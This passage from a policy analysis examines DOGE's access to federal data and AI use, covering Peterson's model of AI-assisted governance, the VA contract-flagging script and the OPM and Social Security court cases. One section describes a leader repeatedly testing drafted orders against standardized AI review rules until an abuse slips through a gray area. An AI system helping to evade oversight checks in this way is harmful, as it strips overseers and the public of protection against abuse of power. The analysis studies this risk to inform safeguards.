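|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Fourth | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Fifth | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

A reviewer who judges each reform alone sees a gain of 2 from each, so he approves all five and believes the country is 10 units better off. If he counted the interactions between reforms, he would see that the fourth does 4 units of harm and the fifth does 5, each for a benefit of 3, and that the five together produce no net gain. The government should have stopped after the second or third.

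The fifth reform is no worse in itself than the first, and it does the most damage only because it comes last. So a critic can't point to any single reform that captured the state, and a defender can truthfully say that each was reasonable.

Something like this happened with Hungary's election law, as Scheppele describes in *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order*. German law lets the size of electoral districts deviate by up to 25 percent. That does little harm there because half the members of parliament come from party lists, and Germany allocates those seats to restore proportionality. After taking office in 2010, Viktor Orbán's government halved the number of seats in Hungary's parliament and redrew every district, with sizes that varied by as much as 25 percent. For the party-list seats, it borrowed an Italian rule that compensates the winner. The result was one of the most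 disproportionate systems in Europe, but the government could tell anyone who objected to the districts that Germany did the same.

Another article by Scheppele, listed in Democracy Paradox's *Kim Lane Scheppele on Hungary's Narrow Path Back to Democracy* (2026), is subtitled "Why Government Checklists Do Not Work". Hungary is good evidence that individually acceptable parts can make a harmful whole, but one government chose those parts, so it is poor evidence that this can happen through unplanned drift.

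Early steps can also make later ones more likely. *Cost-Lowering Slippery Slopes*, by the law professor Eugene Volokh in The Volokh Conspiracy, considers whether someone might oppose gun registration because it could make confiscation more likely. A person can want registration without confiscation, but the first may lower the cost of the second. Similarly, an agency that has paid to link its databases for fraud checks can search them for another purpose at little extra cost. Volokh's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes*, also in The Volokh Conspiracy, offers another explanation, which is that people resist losing a right outright but tolerate its slow erosion.

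Peterson (2026) formally models this worry in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*. AI gives uncertain answers, so a government that uses it for legal decisions needs fixed rules for which actions pass review and which are flagged. These rules help overseers spot blatant abuse, but they also help a later leader who wants to weaken the checks on his power. He can draft an order, see whether it passes, and revise it until something harmful gets through a gray area of the law. With human reviewers, he would have to persuade many people to accept the same reading of the law, and one of them might leak.

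In Peterson's model, the chance that such a leader succeeds is 1 − exp(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + ηxs. Here x is how much government work passes through the system, s is how standardized its rules are, μ₀ is the risk that would exist without the system, and η scales the risk the system adds and is lower when safeguards are strong. Because x and s multiply, doubling both quadruples the added risk. If μ₀ is 0.05 and η is 1, which are again invented numbers, the leader's chance is about 9 percent when x and s are both 0.2, 19 percent when both are 0.4, and 50 percent when both are 0.8. Agencies tend to raise x and s together, because as more cases go through the system, staff have less time to consider each one and need more uniform rules.

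Peterson also finds that standardization can start out protective and later become harmful. The first rounds stop the most blatant abuses. Later rounds have fewer abuses left to stop, but they still make the rules easier to learn and exploit. A reviewer may therefore approve a harmful round because the previous one made the government safer.

### Where the argument can fail

Peterson's formula assumes that scale and standardization interact, and the five-reform example assumes that every pair of reforms does. Neither shows that real reforms interact this way. If each pair in the example added half a unit of risk, the fifth reform's benefit would equal the risk it added, and the other four would be worth having. If each pair added less than that, the reviewer who approved all five would have been right. Many real pairs probably add nothing, since a translation tool for border officers has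 little to do with a payroll system. Peterson expects the effect to be weaker where AI only advises, where few people can test drafts against the rules, and where the reviewers are independent of the officials who carry out the decision. He also finds that better records, taken by themselves, lower the risk.

The critics have described plausible interactions between DOGE's changes, but they haven't measured any in the US government. Showing that the changes add up to capture requires explaining which ones make each other more dangerous, and how, rather than just listing many of them.

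The argument also weakens if a later government can undo the steps. If one edit can redirect an agency, as in Schneier and Sanders' example, the next president can reverse it with another. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that some faults may be easier to correct in AI systems than in people. But an edit won't bring back experienced staff who have left, and it helps only if a new president takes office and wants to make it.

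Peterson expects governments to undo some of the damage and then stop. In the example of the five reforms, suppose removing a reform carries a penalty of 1.5 units, apart from the lost benefit. Removing one reform cuts risk by 5 units and gives up 3 units of benefit. The gain of 2 exceeds the penalty, so the government removes it. Removing another would cut risk by only 4 units, for a gain of 1, so the government leaves it in place. It ends up with four reforms, although it would have chosen two or three if it were starting again.

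Orbán has since lost an election, so his election law did not make him impossible to vote out. ECPS, a European research center on populism, says the question now is whether Hungary can rebuild democracy when the old government's legal structures are so deeply entrenched. Scheppele's priorities are to reform the constitutional court, restore judicial checks and change the election law. Hungary's experience suggests that capture by small steps may not be permanent, but that undoing it probably takes much more than voting out the leader.

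Finally, checks on the government might grow along with its power. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they reason in writing and leave records that other AI systems can search. It recommends that the government log its use of AI, that software report suspicious behavior to oversight bodies, and that GAO get more capacity for audits. O'Keefe and his coauthors ask whether government AI could automatically obey court orders or alert Congress to abuses. If it could, automation might make it harder for officials to hide abuses.

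The checks would have to grow quickly, though. In the five-reform example, the fourth reform needs 1 unit of new protection to break even and the fifth needs 2, so adding the same small safeguard each time eventually falls short. Peterson thinks safeguards usually lag because they need legislation, money and independent staff, while agencies get the benefits of automation right away. Rozenshtein notes that a president can also veto limits on his own power. Records help auditors only if they can see them, and agencies withheld records on DOGE from GAO.

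## Three other diagnoses: broken rules, lost capacity, entrenched software

An agency can withhold records from an auditor without AI, and much of what alarmed people about DOGE didn't require AI either. Some critics blame officials who broke the law, reformers who didn't know what they were doing, or software that will stay in use after the people who installed it leave. They don't see what happened as modernization or a new kind of capture.

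### Ordinary lawbreaking

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says that government scandals often involve legal gray areas, but that the objections to DOGE's data access rest on clear statutory protections. It sees the problem as simply people in power acting as though the rules don't apply to them.

Lawfare, a legal publication, reaches a similar conclusion about DOGE's use of AI on Department of Education records. If an outside company ran the model, that company received the records. The case would be less clear if the model ran on the government's own computers, but even then, letting DOGE staff see the records was probably a prohibited disclosure, and none of the Privacy Act's exceptions covered it. The analysis depends on who saw the records and hardly at all on what the software did with them. Someone who agrees can fairly call talk of AI capture a distraction,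 because it encourages people to wait for new laws when they could enforce the old ones.

The lawbreaking view explains the OPM case better than the competing views do. A judge found the access unlawful, which modernizers have to explain. Scholars who fear capture have to explain what AI added, since the case was about system permissions.

The claim that the existing rules are adequate is much less convincing. The Privacy Act gives judges few tools, as *How to Stop DOGE from Building a Database of Ruin* illustrates with a lawsuit over the Treasury's databases. Nineteen state attorneys general sued to keep DOGE out of systems that hold bank account and Social Security numbers. They won a temporary restraining order, but after three months of litigation the judge ruled that one DOGE staffer could see some of the data once he had completed a training course. Several of DOGE's legal critics also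 think the law is too weak. The Center for American Progress itself complains that even after someone proves a violation, nobody has to delete the data, dismantle the systems built with it or revoke the decisions based on it. Brookings adds that the standard for "routine use" is vague enough for agencies to write themselves broad permissions, and Rep. Trahan's office wants Congress to modernize the act.

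The rules on government AI are even easier to get around. Most come from executive orders or agency directives, which the president is not legally bound to follow, according to DiNapoli's *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026). The president can also have them rewritten. In April 2025, OMB replaced its Biden-era AI memo with one that postponed the deadline for minimum safeguards until the following year, law professor Michael Karanicolas writes in *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation*, published in The Regulatory Review. Karanicolas points out that risk assessments work only if agencies carry them out in good faith, and Cote remarked in the OPM case that procedures depend on the people who follow them. But an administration that postpones a safeguard by amending its own memo hasn't broken any law. Enforcement can't stop a series of legal steps like those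 Orbán used to change Hungary's elections.

### Oversold tools

Musk boasted that AI could help cut a trillion dollars of government spending, but he cut only a fraction of that. *Using AI to Reform Government is Much Harder Than it Looks* (Green, 2025) gives three reasons why such plans disappoint.

Tests of AI don't resemble the work professionals do. A model may pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Green makes the same point about software engineers, who have to follow security protocols and fit their code into large existing systems. He thought AI could not do this.

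Tools also fail when they don't give staff the information they're looking for. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm helped social workers choose which families to investigate for child maltreatment. It predicted children's safety over two years, but the social workers were worried about immediate danger, so they often ignored it.

People struggle to tell good AI advice from bad. They tend to trust it too much, and explaining the advice can make them trust it more. Police have relied on plainly wrong facial recognition matches to arrest Black men who had no connection to the crime.

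Green was writing about the tools of mid-2025, and better models may close the gap between tests and real work. They are less likely to fix the other two problems, which depend on how well engineers understand an agency and how carefully its staff check the results. Karanicolas thinks the problem of understanding is getting worse. A decade ago agencies knew their subjects but lacked technical expertise, and now they are losing their subject experts.

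### What DOGE saved

DOGE's Wall of Receipts web page lists $215 billion in claimed savings, including $110 billion from canceled contracts, grants and leases. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) compared the $110 billion figure with federal spending records.

DOGE listed 13,476 contracts as terminated, for savings of $61 billion. But $27.4 billion of that came from contracts that no agency had terminated. That included $1.7 billion for IT support at military hospitals and clinics. DOGE and Pentagon officials had agreed to leave that contract alone, and they did, but DOGE still listed the saving. DOGE also claimed $4 billion from an Air Force contract after the Air Force lowered its maximum value by $3.75 billion. The Air Force can raise the maximum again if it needs the services, so the change may not save any money.

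GAO examined 21 contracts at the Defense Department and HHS and found that the agencies had released $77.8 million they had previously committed. About $50 million came from a COVID testing contract for which DOGE had claimed no savings. The sample is too small and selective to support an estimate for the whole list.

For grants, GAO could not verify how DOGE had calculated 96 percent of the $49 billion it claimed in savings. Leases involve far less money, but their records are good enough to check. DOGE claimed $113 million in lease savings, and GAO found $31.8 million. The entries on DOGE's page added up to only $53.5 million, and 108 of the 264 leases were already set to end when Trump created DOGE.

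GAO does not say whether the overall figure is too high or too low. DOGE's data aren't enough to determine this, and DOGE did not answer GAO's questions. CBS News separately checked three of the largest cuts DOGE had claimed by August 2025 and found that they had saved less than 3 percent of what DOGE said (*DOGE's "wall of receipts" riddled with inaccuracies and unsubstantiated claims*, 2026).

This is good evidence that DOGE oversold its results, which weakens the modernizers' case. It is weaker evidence of incompetence, because competent people also inflate their numbers when they want to look successful.

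### The Veterans Affairs script

A script that DOGE used at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is better evidence. In February 2025, Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA has about 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, started work there for DOGE on 17 March. By the next day he had used AI to help write a script to find contracts the department could do without. ProPublica obtained the script and the list it produced and showed them to half a dozen experts, who all said the script was flawed.

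The script gave an AI model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. The model copied details such as the contract's number and total value, then decided whether the contract was "munchable", meaning the VA could cancel it. ProPublica also published an analysis of the instructions, which told the model to spare anything that directly supported patient care, and to flag diversity programs, "soft services" and work that VA staff could easily do themselves. Several of these terms had no clear definition, and the instructions didn't explain how the VA works or which contracts the law requires.

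The model listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct values were in public databases. It flagged internet service for VA offices because that was "multiple layers removed" from patient care. It also flagged a contract for the upkeep of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. It had found none of the details it searched for on that contract, and the reason it gave was a lack of evidence of a medical purpose. It marked more than 500 other contracts as work the VA could bring in-house, though the department had a hiring freeze.

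The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the VA had canceled at least two dozen of them by June 2025. One paid for maintaining a gene sequencer used to develop cancer treatments. ProPublica does not establish that the VA canceled these contracts because of the script. The VA says its own experts and senior staff review every decision several times. Lavingia says staff corrected the dollar values and that he "would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says".

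Human review is a serious defense, but its value depends on how much time and information the reviewers have. Before Lavingia arrived, DOGE had sometimes given VA employees only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited their responses to 255 characters. Many employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. If Green is right that people trust AI advice too readily, rushed reviewers would probably miss many of the model's mistakes.

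DOGE had extensive access but got little out of it, and incompetence explains this better than either modernization or capture does. A skilled modernizer would have looked up the contract values, and someone planning to control the VA would have had little use for a list that included its internet connection.

But a government can get worse at serving people and still control them just as well. A bad script still does damage if the people who use it have the authority to cancel contracts. Schneier on Security's *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025) describes another DOGE tool, meant to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Even if the tool misread many of those rules, its use could still free companies from them. Green himself thinks faith in AI reform gives cover to a right-wing takeover of government processes, so he doesn't treat incompetence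 and capture as alternatives.

Incompetence may also be temporary. Lavingia used an old model because the VA already had a contract for it, although OpenAI's models could by then process more than 50 times as much text. His successor could fix that part of the script by using a newer model.

### Software that nobody can fire

A September 2026 commentary in the Washington Examiner says in its headline that AI is making the swamp "unfireable". It notes that the Departments of Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security account for 384 of the 445 AI uses that agencies class as high-impact.

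Software could limit a leader's choices once an agency depends on it. The VA, for example, receives more than 2 million disability claims a year and takes 130 days on average to decide one. In March 2025, a senior VA official told DOGE that a small pilot had processed 3 percent of recent claims in under 30 days, and that the aim was to raise that share to 30 percent and beyond with the help of AI. If the VA succeeded and let most of its claims staff go, veterans would be better off, but a later secretary who distrusted the software couldn't switch it off without bringing back the delays.

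Karanicolas gives other reasons why agencies might keep bad software. They tend to overestimate what AI can do, and they don't like to write off money they have already spent. If a court finds one enforcement action unlawful because of a faulty AI system, the ruling could cast doubt on years of other actions, so an agency may prefer to keep defending the system. He recommends that when agencies adopt an AI system, they also plan how to retire it.

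However, a leader who wants different results can keep the software and, as Schneier and Sanders point out, edit its instructions instead of replacing thousands of people. Lavingia thinks he probably added some lines to his script after a colleague at DOGE complained that it wasn't aggressive enough. ProPublica found that whenever the instructions addressed an earlier mistake, the mistake was flagging too few contracts. The Washington Examiner commentary *AI can help fix America’s quasi-deep state* welcomes this kind of control and argues that Trump can use AI to make sure the remaining bureaucrats are loyal and carry out his policies.

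The new instructions may not work as intended, though. Lavingia told the model to flag diversity contracts, but it flagged very few for that reason, perhaps because the first few pages of a contract seldom mention diversity. A leader also needs access to the instructions, which a vendor may control.

The entrenchment view explains better than its rivals how a change can become permanent without anyone wanting it to, but it leaves out whom the software constrains. A system that is hard to remove but easy to redirect limits Congress and any later reformer who wants to bring back human officials. It also gives more control to whoever writes its instructions, so this kind of entrenchment is closer to capture than to a check on it.

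### Where the positions part

The modernizers, the scholars who fear capture and the three groups of critics disagree about six things:

1. Access: defenders of DOGE say its staff needed broad access to modernize federal systems, and critics say that much narrower permissions would have been enough.
2. Reversal: people who trust the existing rules expect courts to undo unlawful access, while those who fear capture or entrenchment expect copied data, dismissals and new software to outlast a ruling.
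3. Linking: joined databases may only help agencies do their existing jobs, as modernizers believe, or they may give the government a power over people that no single agency had.
4. Discretion: scholars who fear capture think automation gives it to whoever writes the software's instructions, but agencies say that their own staff still make the decisions.
5. Staff: one side believes that civil servants protect the public by delaying or refusing bad orders, and the other that they obstruct a president whom voters chose.
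6. Vendors: if one company supplies a system the government can't do without, either the president controls it through the contract or the company gains a hold over the president.

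## Did modernization require the access? The personnel records case

In *AFGE v. OPM*, federal workers and their unions sued over the access that OPM had given DOGE staff. The government replied that the staff needed it to modernize OPM's systems. Judge Denise Cote therefore had to decide from emails and sworn testimony whether the staff needed the access, a question that both sides usually answer by assertion alone. On 20 October 2026 she ruled for the workers in a 39-page opinion.

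### How DOGE staff got in

The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), the Association of Administrative Law Judges and several individual workers sued OPM, the US DOGE Service and Elon Musk on 11 February 2025, three weeks after the first grants of access, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026). Much of the inside detail comes from AFGE's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the union quotes OPM's emails. The memorandum is the plaintiffs' account, and it covers 16 DOGE staff, while Cote counted 20.

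The systems in dispute hold personnel folders, performance reviews, job applications and health insurance records, including Social Security numbers, bank details and information about the health care of employees' families. Around 20 January 2025, after a "911-esque" call, OPM's IT team gave three DOGE engineers administrative access. A week later, OPM's acting director, Chuck Ezell, wrote that no changes were planned yet, but that OPM "might need to move quickly" if that became necessary. The next day, OPM's IT director told the team that three more engineers needed access that day. Ezell also warned that the engineers wouldn't have much time for presentations on what the systems were, even though they were about to get the power to change them. By 7 February, all 16 had administrative access to at least one system.

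Access to the 14 systems varied among the 20 people. In the union's own list, nine of the 16 had administrative access to only one system, USA Performance, which holds performance reviews, while one engineer had it on eight. The government disputes that USA Performance contains anything the Privacy Act protects, but a published privacy assessment of the system lists Social Security numbers among its data. Performance reviews would also help anyone choosing whom to dismiss.

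OPM normally requires new staff to complete security and privacy training before they get access to its systems. Biometric Update reports that many DOGE staff acknowledged completing it only weeks after they had access. Noah Peters, a lawyer and senior adviser, got access on 24 January 2025 and finished his training on 5 April 2026, more than nine months after his access ended. The American Federation of Government Employees found evidence that three of the 16 DOGE staff had trained beforehand. OPM said that another three trained on 19 February 2025, which was also a filing deadline in the case.

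While DOGE staff were gaining permissions, career database administrators temporarily lost theirs. The union says this stopped the administrators from seeing what the DOGE engineers were doing. It probably did, at least in part, but that doesn't prove that anyone removed their permissions for that reason.

### Why the modernization defense failed

The government relied on the Privacy Act's need-to-know exception, so it had to show both that DOGE staff worked for OPM and that their work required the records.

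It was already doubtful that the 16 people on the union's list worked for OPM. All had OPM titles such as "expert" or "senior advisor", but OPM did not pay 12 of them. Ten were also on loan to DOGE, employed by it or volunteering for it. In June 2025, Cote wrote that someone can be on loan to several agencies but can't be an employee of more than one at a time. Trump's order didn't help the government much either, because it told agencies to open their systems to the US DOGE Service, which is not part of OPM.

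The defense was weaker on need. Greg Hogan, then OPM's chief information officer, testified that the agency had granted some of the access because DOGE staff might eventually need it. Courts require more than a possible future need. In *Bigelow v. Department of Defense* (2000), a federal appeals court considered whether an official had examined a record as part of his assigned duties and whether he had to examine it to do them properly. Cote had already said in 2025 that believing someone may need a record later does not count as need.

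Hogan also testified that OPM could fulfill a new request for access within minutes. This undercut the best practical reason for granting access early, which is to keep a team from having to stop work while it waits. He was presumably describing how long it takes to switch on a permission, though, and getting approval can take much longer. According to the American Federation of Government Employees, Hogan had also written that DOGE staff "never needed" the access. Two words quoted in an opponent's brief are weak evidence, but they are consistent with his testimony.

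Cote looked for a record from the time that connected each person's duties to the systems OPM had opened to them, and found none. This was probably the easiest of the failures to avoid, because a manager could have written one sentence per person naming the job and the system it involved. That might have been easy for most of the engineers, but it is harder to guess what the sentence would have said about Peters, a lawyer, since rebuilding performance-review software is not usually a lawyer's job.

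David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at OPM, testified that he had worked on modernization projects at two federal agencies without seeing the personal data in the systems. The projects included the Affordable Care Act system and the government's visa systems, and some required large changes to the code. He compared the work to modernizing a bank's vaults, which doesn't require going through what customers keep in them. Nesting was the plaintiffs' expert, so his testimony calls for some caution, but Cote noted that the government never explained why DOGE's projects had to be different. She wrote that "IT modernization does not necessarily require access to confidential PII" (personally identifiable information).

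More than a year into the case, the government argued for the first time that OPM's staff need "aggregated workforce data" to carry out the agency's duties under federal law. Aggregated data means totals, such as how many engineers the government employs or how many people will retire next year. OPM's staff may well need those totals, but DOGE staff had administrative access to files on named people.

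The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, was less skeptical in *AFT v. Bessent* (2025), another case about DOGE's access to agency data. Two of the three judges wrote that it "does not stretch the imagination" to think that someone modernizing a system would need administrator-level access to it. They ruled early in the case, without the technical testimony that Cote had, and in April 2026 the losing side was still asking for a rehearing. Even so, their intuition is reasonable, because an engineer who can't change a system's settings will have trouble replacing it.

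But Nesting and the two judges could all be right, because controlling software is different from seeing the records in it. A team can often rebuild a program using a test copy filled with made-up records. That may be impractical for some old systems, and the government would have had a much better case if its lawyers could have shown that OPM's were among them. OPM was in the best position to supply that evidence but didn't.

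### Two violations of the Privacy Act

Cote found that OPM had broken two provisions of the Act. The first restricts disclosure. In her June 2025 opinion she had held that OPM disclosed the records as soon as it gave DOGE staff access, whether or not they ever logged in. Once an agency grants access, it no longer controls who reads the records, and it may not find out afterward who did. Since the need-to-know exception didn't apply, the disclosures were unlawful.

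The second provision requires agencies to protect the records they hold. OPM had sensible security rules, including least privilege and training before access, but officials set them aside for DOGE staff and instead followed what Cote called in 2025 "a principle of maximum privilege". The danger has little to do with what DOGE staff intended, because an administrator's account is valuable to a hacker even if its owner never uses it. OPM suffered a major data breach in 2014, and an appeals court later put the number of people in its systems at more than 21 million.

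The Privacy Act doesn't let courts order an agency to stop disclosing records, so the workers had sued under the Administrative Procedure Act. The two violations made OPM's action unlawful under that act as well. The workers also had to show that OPM had taken "final agency action", meaning a completed decision with legal consequences, and that they had no other adequate remedy. Cote had accepted both points in 2025. OPM had decided within days of Trump's inauguration to give DOGE staff broad access, and had carried out the decision. Damages would have done little for people who wanted the access to end.

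The requirement of final agency action can decide a case by itself. In March 2026, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ruled against unions trying to keep DOGE out of the Treasury's payment data, because the unions had not shown any such action, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions’ Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026). In a case about the Departments of Labor and Health and Human Services, Judge John Bates refused to rule for either side. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* reports that the parties still disagreed about basic facts, including whether DOGE had arranged its staff's jobs so that the staff were not really employees of those agencies. Cote's ruling is therefore about what happened at OPM, and defenders of DOGE can fairly object if someone cites it as proof that DOGE's access was illegal everywhere.

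### What OPM did afterward

OPM behaved better after the preliminary ruling against it. On 20 June 2025 Cote issued a preliminary injunction that blocked DOGE staff's access. She also ordered OPM to report on its compliance with the Privacy Act and on DOGE staff's remaining access, according to *Judge orders OPM to submit DOGE access report* (Doubleday, 2025). OPM (2025) told the court that it had chosen not to appeal, had removed all DOGE staff's access to the plaintiffs' personal data and had made its new access rules permanent.

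In July 2025, *Interim Protocols for Authorizing Access to OPM Data Containing Personally Identifying Information* (Hogan and Ronayne, 2025) required OPM staff to take extra steps before giving DOGE personnel any new access to personal data. In November, OPM rewrote the access section of its security policy. The agency now limits access to these systems to its own employees and contractors and excludes people on loan from other agencies, according to *Clinton-Nominated Judge Says DOGE Illegally Accessed Data On Government Workers* (Stieber, 2026).

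OPM staff also investigated internally between 18 May and 5 June 2026, reviewing access logs, account permissions and possible transfers of sensitive records. According to MeriTalk, they found no evidence that DOGE personnel had exported, copied or sent the plaintiffs' personal information outside OPM's systems, and OPM concluded that it had nothing further to fix.

This is evidence in DOGE's favor, and people who say that DOGE carried off the personnel files should address it. The log-in records also support DOGE. The American Federation of Government Employees counts only four DOGE staff who logged in during early 2025 and three later that year. Most of the people with access seem never to have used it, which also makes it harder to argue that they needed it.

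The review has limits, though. OPM was investigating itself, more than a year after the events and while it was asking a judge to end the case. Eight months earlier, it had told the court that it planned no further steps to deal with the past access. OPM could find only what its logs recorded, and someone can read a file on a screen without exporting it. The finding also leaves out data that DOGE staff got without accessing a system themselves. Career employees extracted names and government email addresses and gave them to DOGE staff, who used them to build a government-wide email system. Career employees may also have extracted data for DOGE staff to use in a project to modernize retirement services.

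Stieber reports that Cote called the new policies admirable but noticed that OPM's improvements tended to arrive around deadlines in the lawsuit. Cote also thought that particular people's failures, rather than bad procedures, had caused the trouble. The ban on staff loaned to OPM from elsewhere illustrates her point, because it might not have stopped people whom OPM had appointed and then lent out. Most of the DOGE personnel at OPM already had OPM appointments, and ten of the 16 also had roles at DOGE.

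The government argued that these changes had made the case moot, leaving the court nothing to decide. Cote rejected this in December 2025 because OPM hadn't proved that the changes would stop it from granting unlawful access again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access* (2025). She rejected it again in October 2026. By then DOGE's temporary organization had expired and one DOGE staffer remained at OPM, without access to the personal data. But the US DOGE Service still existed, and OPM still maintained that it had done nothing wrong, so it may well make the same access decisions again.

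The injunction came five months after DOGE staff first received access, and the judgment came after 21 months. Stieber reports that some DOGE staff had access to OPM systems through September 2025, so OPM took more than eight months to withdraw all the permissions.

Cote has not decided what OPM must do now. The workers want her to forbid OPM from using a "need to be prepared" as a reason for disclosure, and to order DOGE staff and anyone else with copies of the records to delete them. They also want a full account of what OPM disclosed. The government says no further order is justified. Cote thought it unclear whether the workers need further relief, and she encouraged the two sides to seek an agreement. The Dispute Index's account, updated on 28 October 2026, lists no appeal or later order.

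### What the ruling establishes

Cote found that OPM gave DOGE staff access to personal records without showing that they needed it. Trujillo (2026), in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, also quotes her finding that nothing in the record showed that "the pursuit of a modernization agenda" prompted the grants of access. Trujillo is one of the workers' lawyers, but the finding is Cote's, and it seriously weakens the argument that the access was routine IT work.

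The emails don't show what prompted the access. Someone may have wanted control of the federal workforce and seen the personnel records as a way to get it. Or a new president had ordered agencies to give DOGE "full and prompt access", and an acting director may not have wanted to be the person who slowed things down. The emails fit the second explanation better. Ezell's message suggests that he didn't know what he would be asked to do next and wanted to be ready. But the emails come from OPM officials, and someone higher up could have had a plan that those officials never heard about.

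The claim in the lawsuit closest to an accusation of capture was that DOGE had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond any authority the law gave it. Cote ruled for the government on that claim, so critics can't cite her ruling as a finding that DOGE seized power. But the ruling does little to vindicate the government, because the workers had not asked for summary judgment on the claim, and Cote had said in 2025 that the Administrative Procedure Act already gave them meaningful relief.

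She also did not find that DOGE staff later misused the records. The clearest known use is the email system, which let OPM write to every federal employee at once. That moved some power to the center, since OPM no longer had to go through the departments to reach their staff. But the system was hardly secret, and it needed only names and addresses. More evidence may come from a separate suit in which five federal employees are challenging DOGE's access to data at OPM and the Treasury. In March 2026 a judge let that case proceed to discovery, where each side can demand the other's records, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit By Fed Workers Allowed to Move Forward* (2026).

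Of the three marks of capture, the OPM case shows concentration fairly clearly, at least for several months. It reveals little about whether the access was used beyond its stated purpose. The permissions are gone, but nobody outside the government can be sure that the reversal is complete, because copies of the records may remain. The case falls well short of capture, but the access went well beyond the ordinary office upgrade that the government described. The Supreme Court allowed similar access at the Social Security Administration to proceed while judges were still deciding whether it was lawful.

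### Which task needs which record?

Cote's reasoning suggests a test for OPM and other agencies. Before granting access, people could ask which record a task needs and whether someone could do the task without it. "Modernization" is too broad an answer to be useful, because it covers jobs with very different needs. The table applies the test to some of these jobs. The email system and the workforce figures come from the case, and the other rows are illustrations.

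| Task | Records it needs | Access that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Email every employee | Names and work addresses | None, if career staff extract the list |
| Analyze the size of the workforce | Totals without names | A report from the database |
| Rewrite a system's software | Often none | Control of the code and a test copy with invented records |
| Correct one retiree's file | That person's file | That file, until the correction is done |
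| Move records to a new system | All of them | Broad access for the few people running the transfer, until it ends |

The last row gives defenders of broad access their strongest case. Someone has to move the old records, and when a transfer fails, someone has to look at the record that caused the failure. The test allows this access if the agency names the people, the system and the date on which the access will end. OPM's managers did not do that for DOGE staff.

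An official who wants access badly enough can always invent a task that requires it. It helps if the agency records the reason at the time, because a reason that a lawyer comes up with a year later tends to be vague, such as "aggregated workforce data". It also helps if the person checking the reason can refuse access. At OPM, the career staff who ran the databases were best placed to question the requests, but some of them had just lost their own access.

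It is harder to control the access that builds up when each request is judged separately. Suppose an engineer has a good reason to work on the payroll system in March, the health insurance system in May and the personnel folders in July, and each request is approved. If nobody withdraws the earlier permissions, by August he can see what a federal employee earns, what treatment her children have had and what her boss thinks of her, though no one decided that he should see all three. To catch this, a reviewer has to check what the engineer can already see as well as what he is asking for.

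## Could courts stop or undo access in time? The Social Security case

When nobody inside an agency refuses a request for access to its records, the people in those records can ask a judge to block it. Three groups with a combined seven million members did this at the Social Security Administration (SSA) in February 2025: the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME), the American Federation of Teachers and the Alliance for Retired Americans. The next month they won a court order that mostly kept DOGE staff away from personal records for about ten weeks, until the Supreme Court intervened.

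The Social Security Administration holds Social Security numbers, bank details, tax records and medical histories for nearly everyone in the country. *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (Heytens, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), from the later appeal, describes how DOGE staff got access to these records. They asked for records with people's names attached, and career officials resigned in the standoff that followed. A new acting head of the agency then granted the request. The DOGE team had 11 members, five of them temporary appointees and six on loan from other agencies.

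### What Hollander allowed

The groups asked for an emergency order on 7 March 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*. Judge Ellen Hollander of the federal district court in Maryland issued a temporary restraining order 13 days later, with a 137-page opinion. On 17 April she replaced it with a preliminary injunction and a 148-page opinion.

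Hollander still let DOGE staff use anonymized data once they had completed the training and background checks that SSA requires of its own employees. They could also see particular records with names attached if they explained in writing why they needed them and why anonymized data would not do, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Gives DOGE Access to Social Security Data* (2025). That is close to the task-by-task test that Cote's reasoning suggests for OPM.

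She also ordered DOGE staff to delete the personal data they already had, remove any software they had installed and leave the agency's code alone. The deletion order might have undone some of the earlier access, whereas a ban on access only limits what people can see from then on.

The government objected that she was preventing the people assigned to find waste and fraud from doing their jobs. Her limits on access would certainly have slowed some of them, but SSA's own employees had long done the same kind of work under strict limits. Judge Robert King of the Fourth Circuit wrote that SSA's evidence showed, at most, that her limits might cause delay.

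### Ten weeks, then a stay

The government asked the Fourth Circuit to suspend the injunction while it appealed. On 30 April the full court refused by nine votes to six. Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025) reports that King, writing for the majority, said DOGE staff had more access than all but a few of SSA's most experienced and trusted employees. Judge Julius Richardson, dissenting, called the case the "legal twin" of *AFT v. Bessent*, the suit over data at the Department of Education and other agencies. Three of the court's judges had already given the government a stay in that suit. Richardson thought the size of SSA's databases made no legal difference.

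On 6 June the Supreme Court granted the stay, over the dissents of Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson. The majority's three-paragraph order listed the four factors that govern a stay, such as whether the government would probably win its appeal, and said that they favored the government, but did not explain why. Jackson wrote that the government had not shown that waiting would harm it, only that it "cannot be bothered to wait".

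The stay also suspended Hollander's order to delete data. On the same day, in a public records case, the justices blocked another judge's order that DOGE produce documents and have its administrator testify. This made it harder to find out what DOGE staff were doing just as they regained access.

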